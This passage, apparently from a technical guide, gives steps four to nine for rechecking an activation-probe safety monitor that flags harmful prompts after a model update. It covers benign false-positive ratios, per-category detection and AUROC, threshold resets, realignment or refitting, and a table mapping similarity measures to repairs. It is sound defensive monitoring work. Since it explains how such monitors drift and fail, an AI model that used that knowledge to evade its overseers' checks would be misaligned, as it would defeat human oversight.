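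4. **Check the benign scores.** Compute the direct count and G at the threshold in use, separately for the two kinds of benign prompt. A ratio outside the range from 0.5 to 2 calls for a repair. A team that cannot tolerate a 90% rise in false positives should choose a narrower range.

5. **Check detection.** Compare the share of harmful prompts flagged in each category with the share before the update, and compute AUROC. Do this even if step 4 found nothing.

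6. **Apply the cheapest repair that fits the fault.** If the benign rate has moved and the ranking is intact, reset the threshold. If AUROC has fallen, or detection in some category is still too low after the reset, realign the activations and reset the threshold again. If that fails, refit the probe.

7. **Use the similarity measures to choose a map or a layer.** Raw cosine, Procrustes distance and SVCCA ignore different changes, so together they suggest what kind of map could undo the drift:

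| Raw cosine | Procrustes distance, centred and scaled | SVCCA | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Near 0 | High | A rotation, with the averages restored |
| Low | Large | High | A full affine map |
| Low | Large | Low | A fresh probe, perhaps at another layer |

These suggestions follow from the formulas, and nobody has tested them on frozen tools. They apply mainly to high-variance directions, so a probe that reads a low-variance direction may be an exception. Plotting CKA by layer can show where a change begins, which helps the team move a probe or decide which SAEs to inspect first. The direct evidence for using CKA this way is limited to Ciaperoni and colleagues' experiment on one small model.

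8. **Test the repaired tool on fresh prompts.** A threshold will always look right on the prompts that set it. Use held-out benign prompts for the false-positive rate and held-out harmful ones for detection, again by category.

9. **Record the outcome with the readings.** Keep the similarity scores, the projected mean shift, G and the result of the recheck together, including for updates that did no damage. After a few dozen independent updates, the team can work out whether CKA adds anything to the other checks for its own model. Move the reference to the new model only if the team refitted the probe there.
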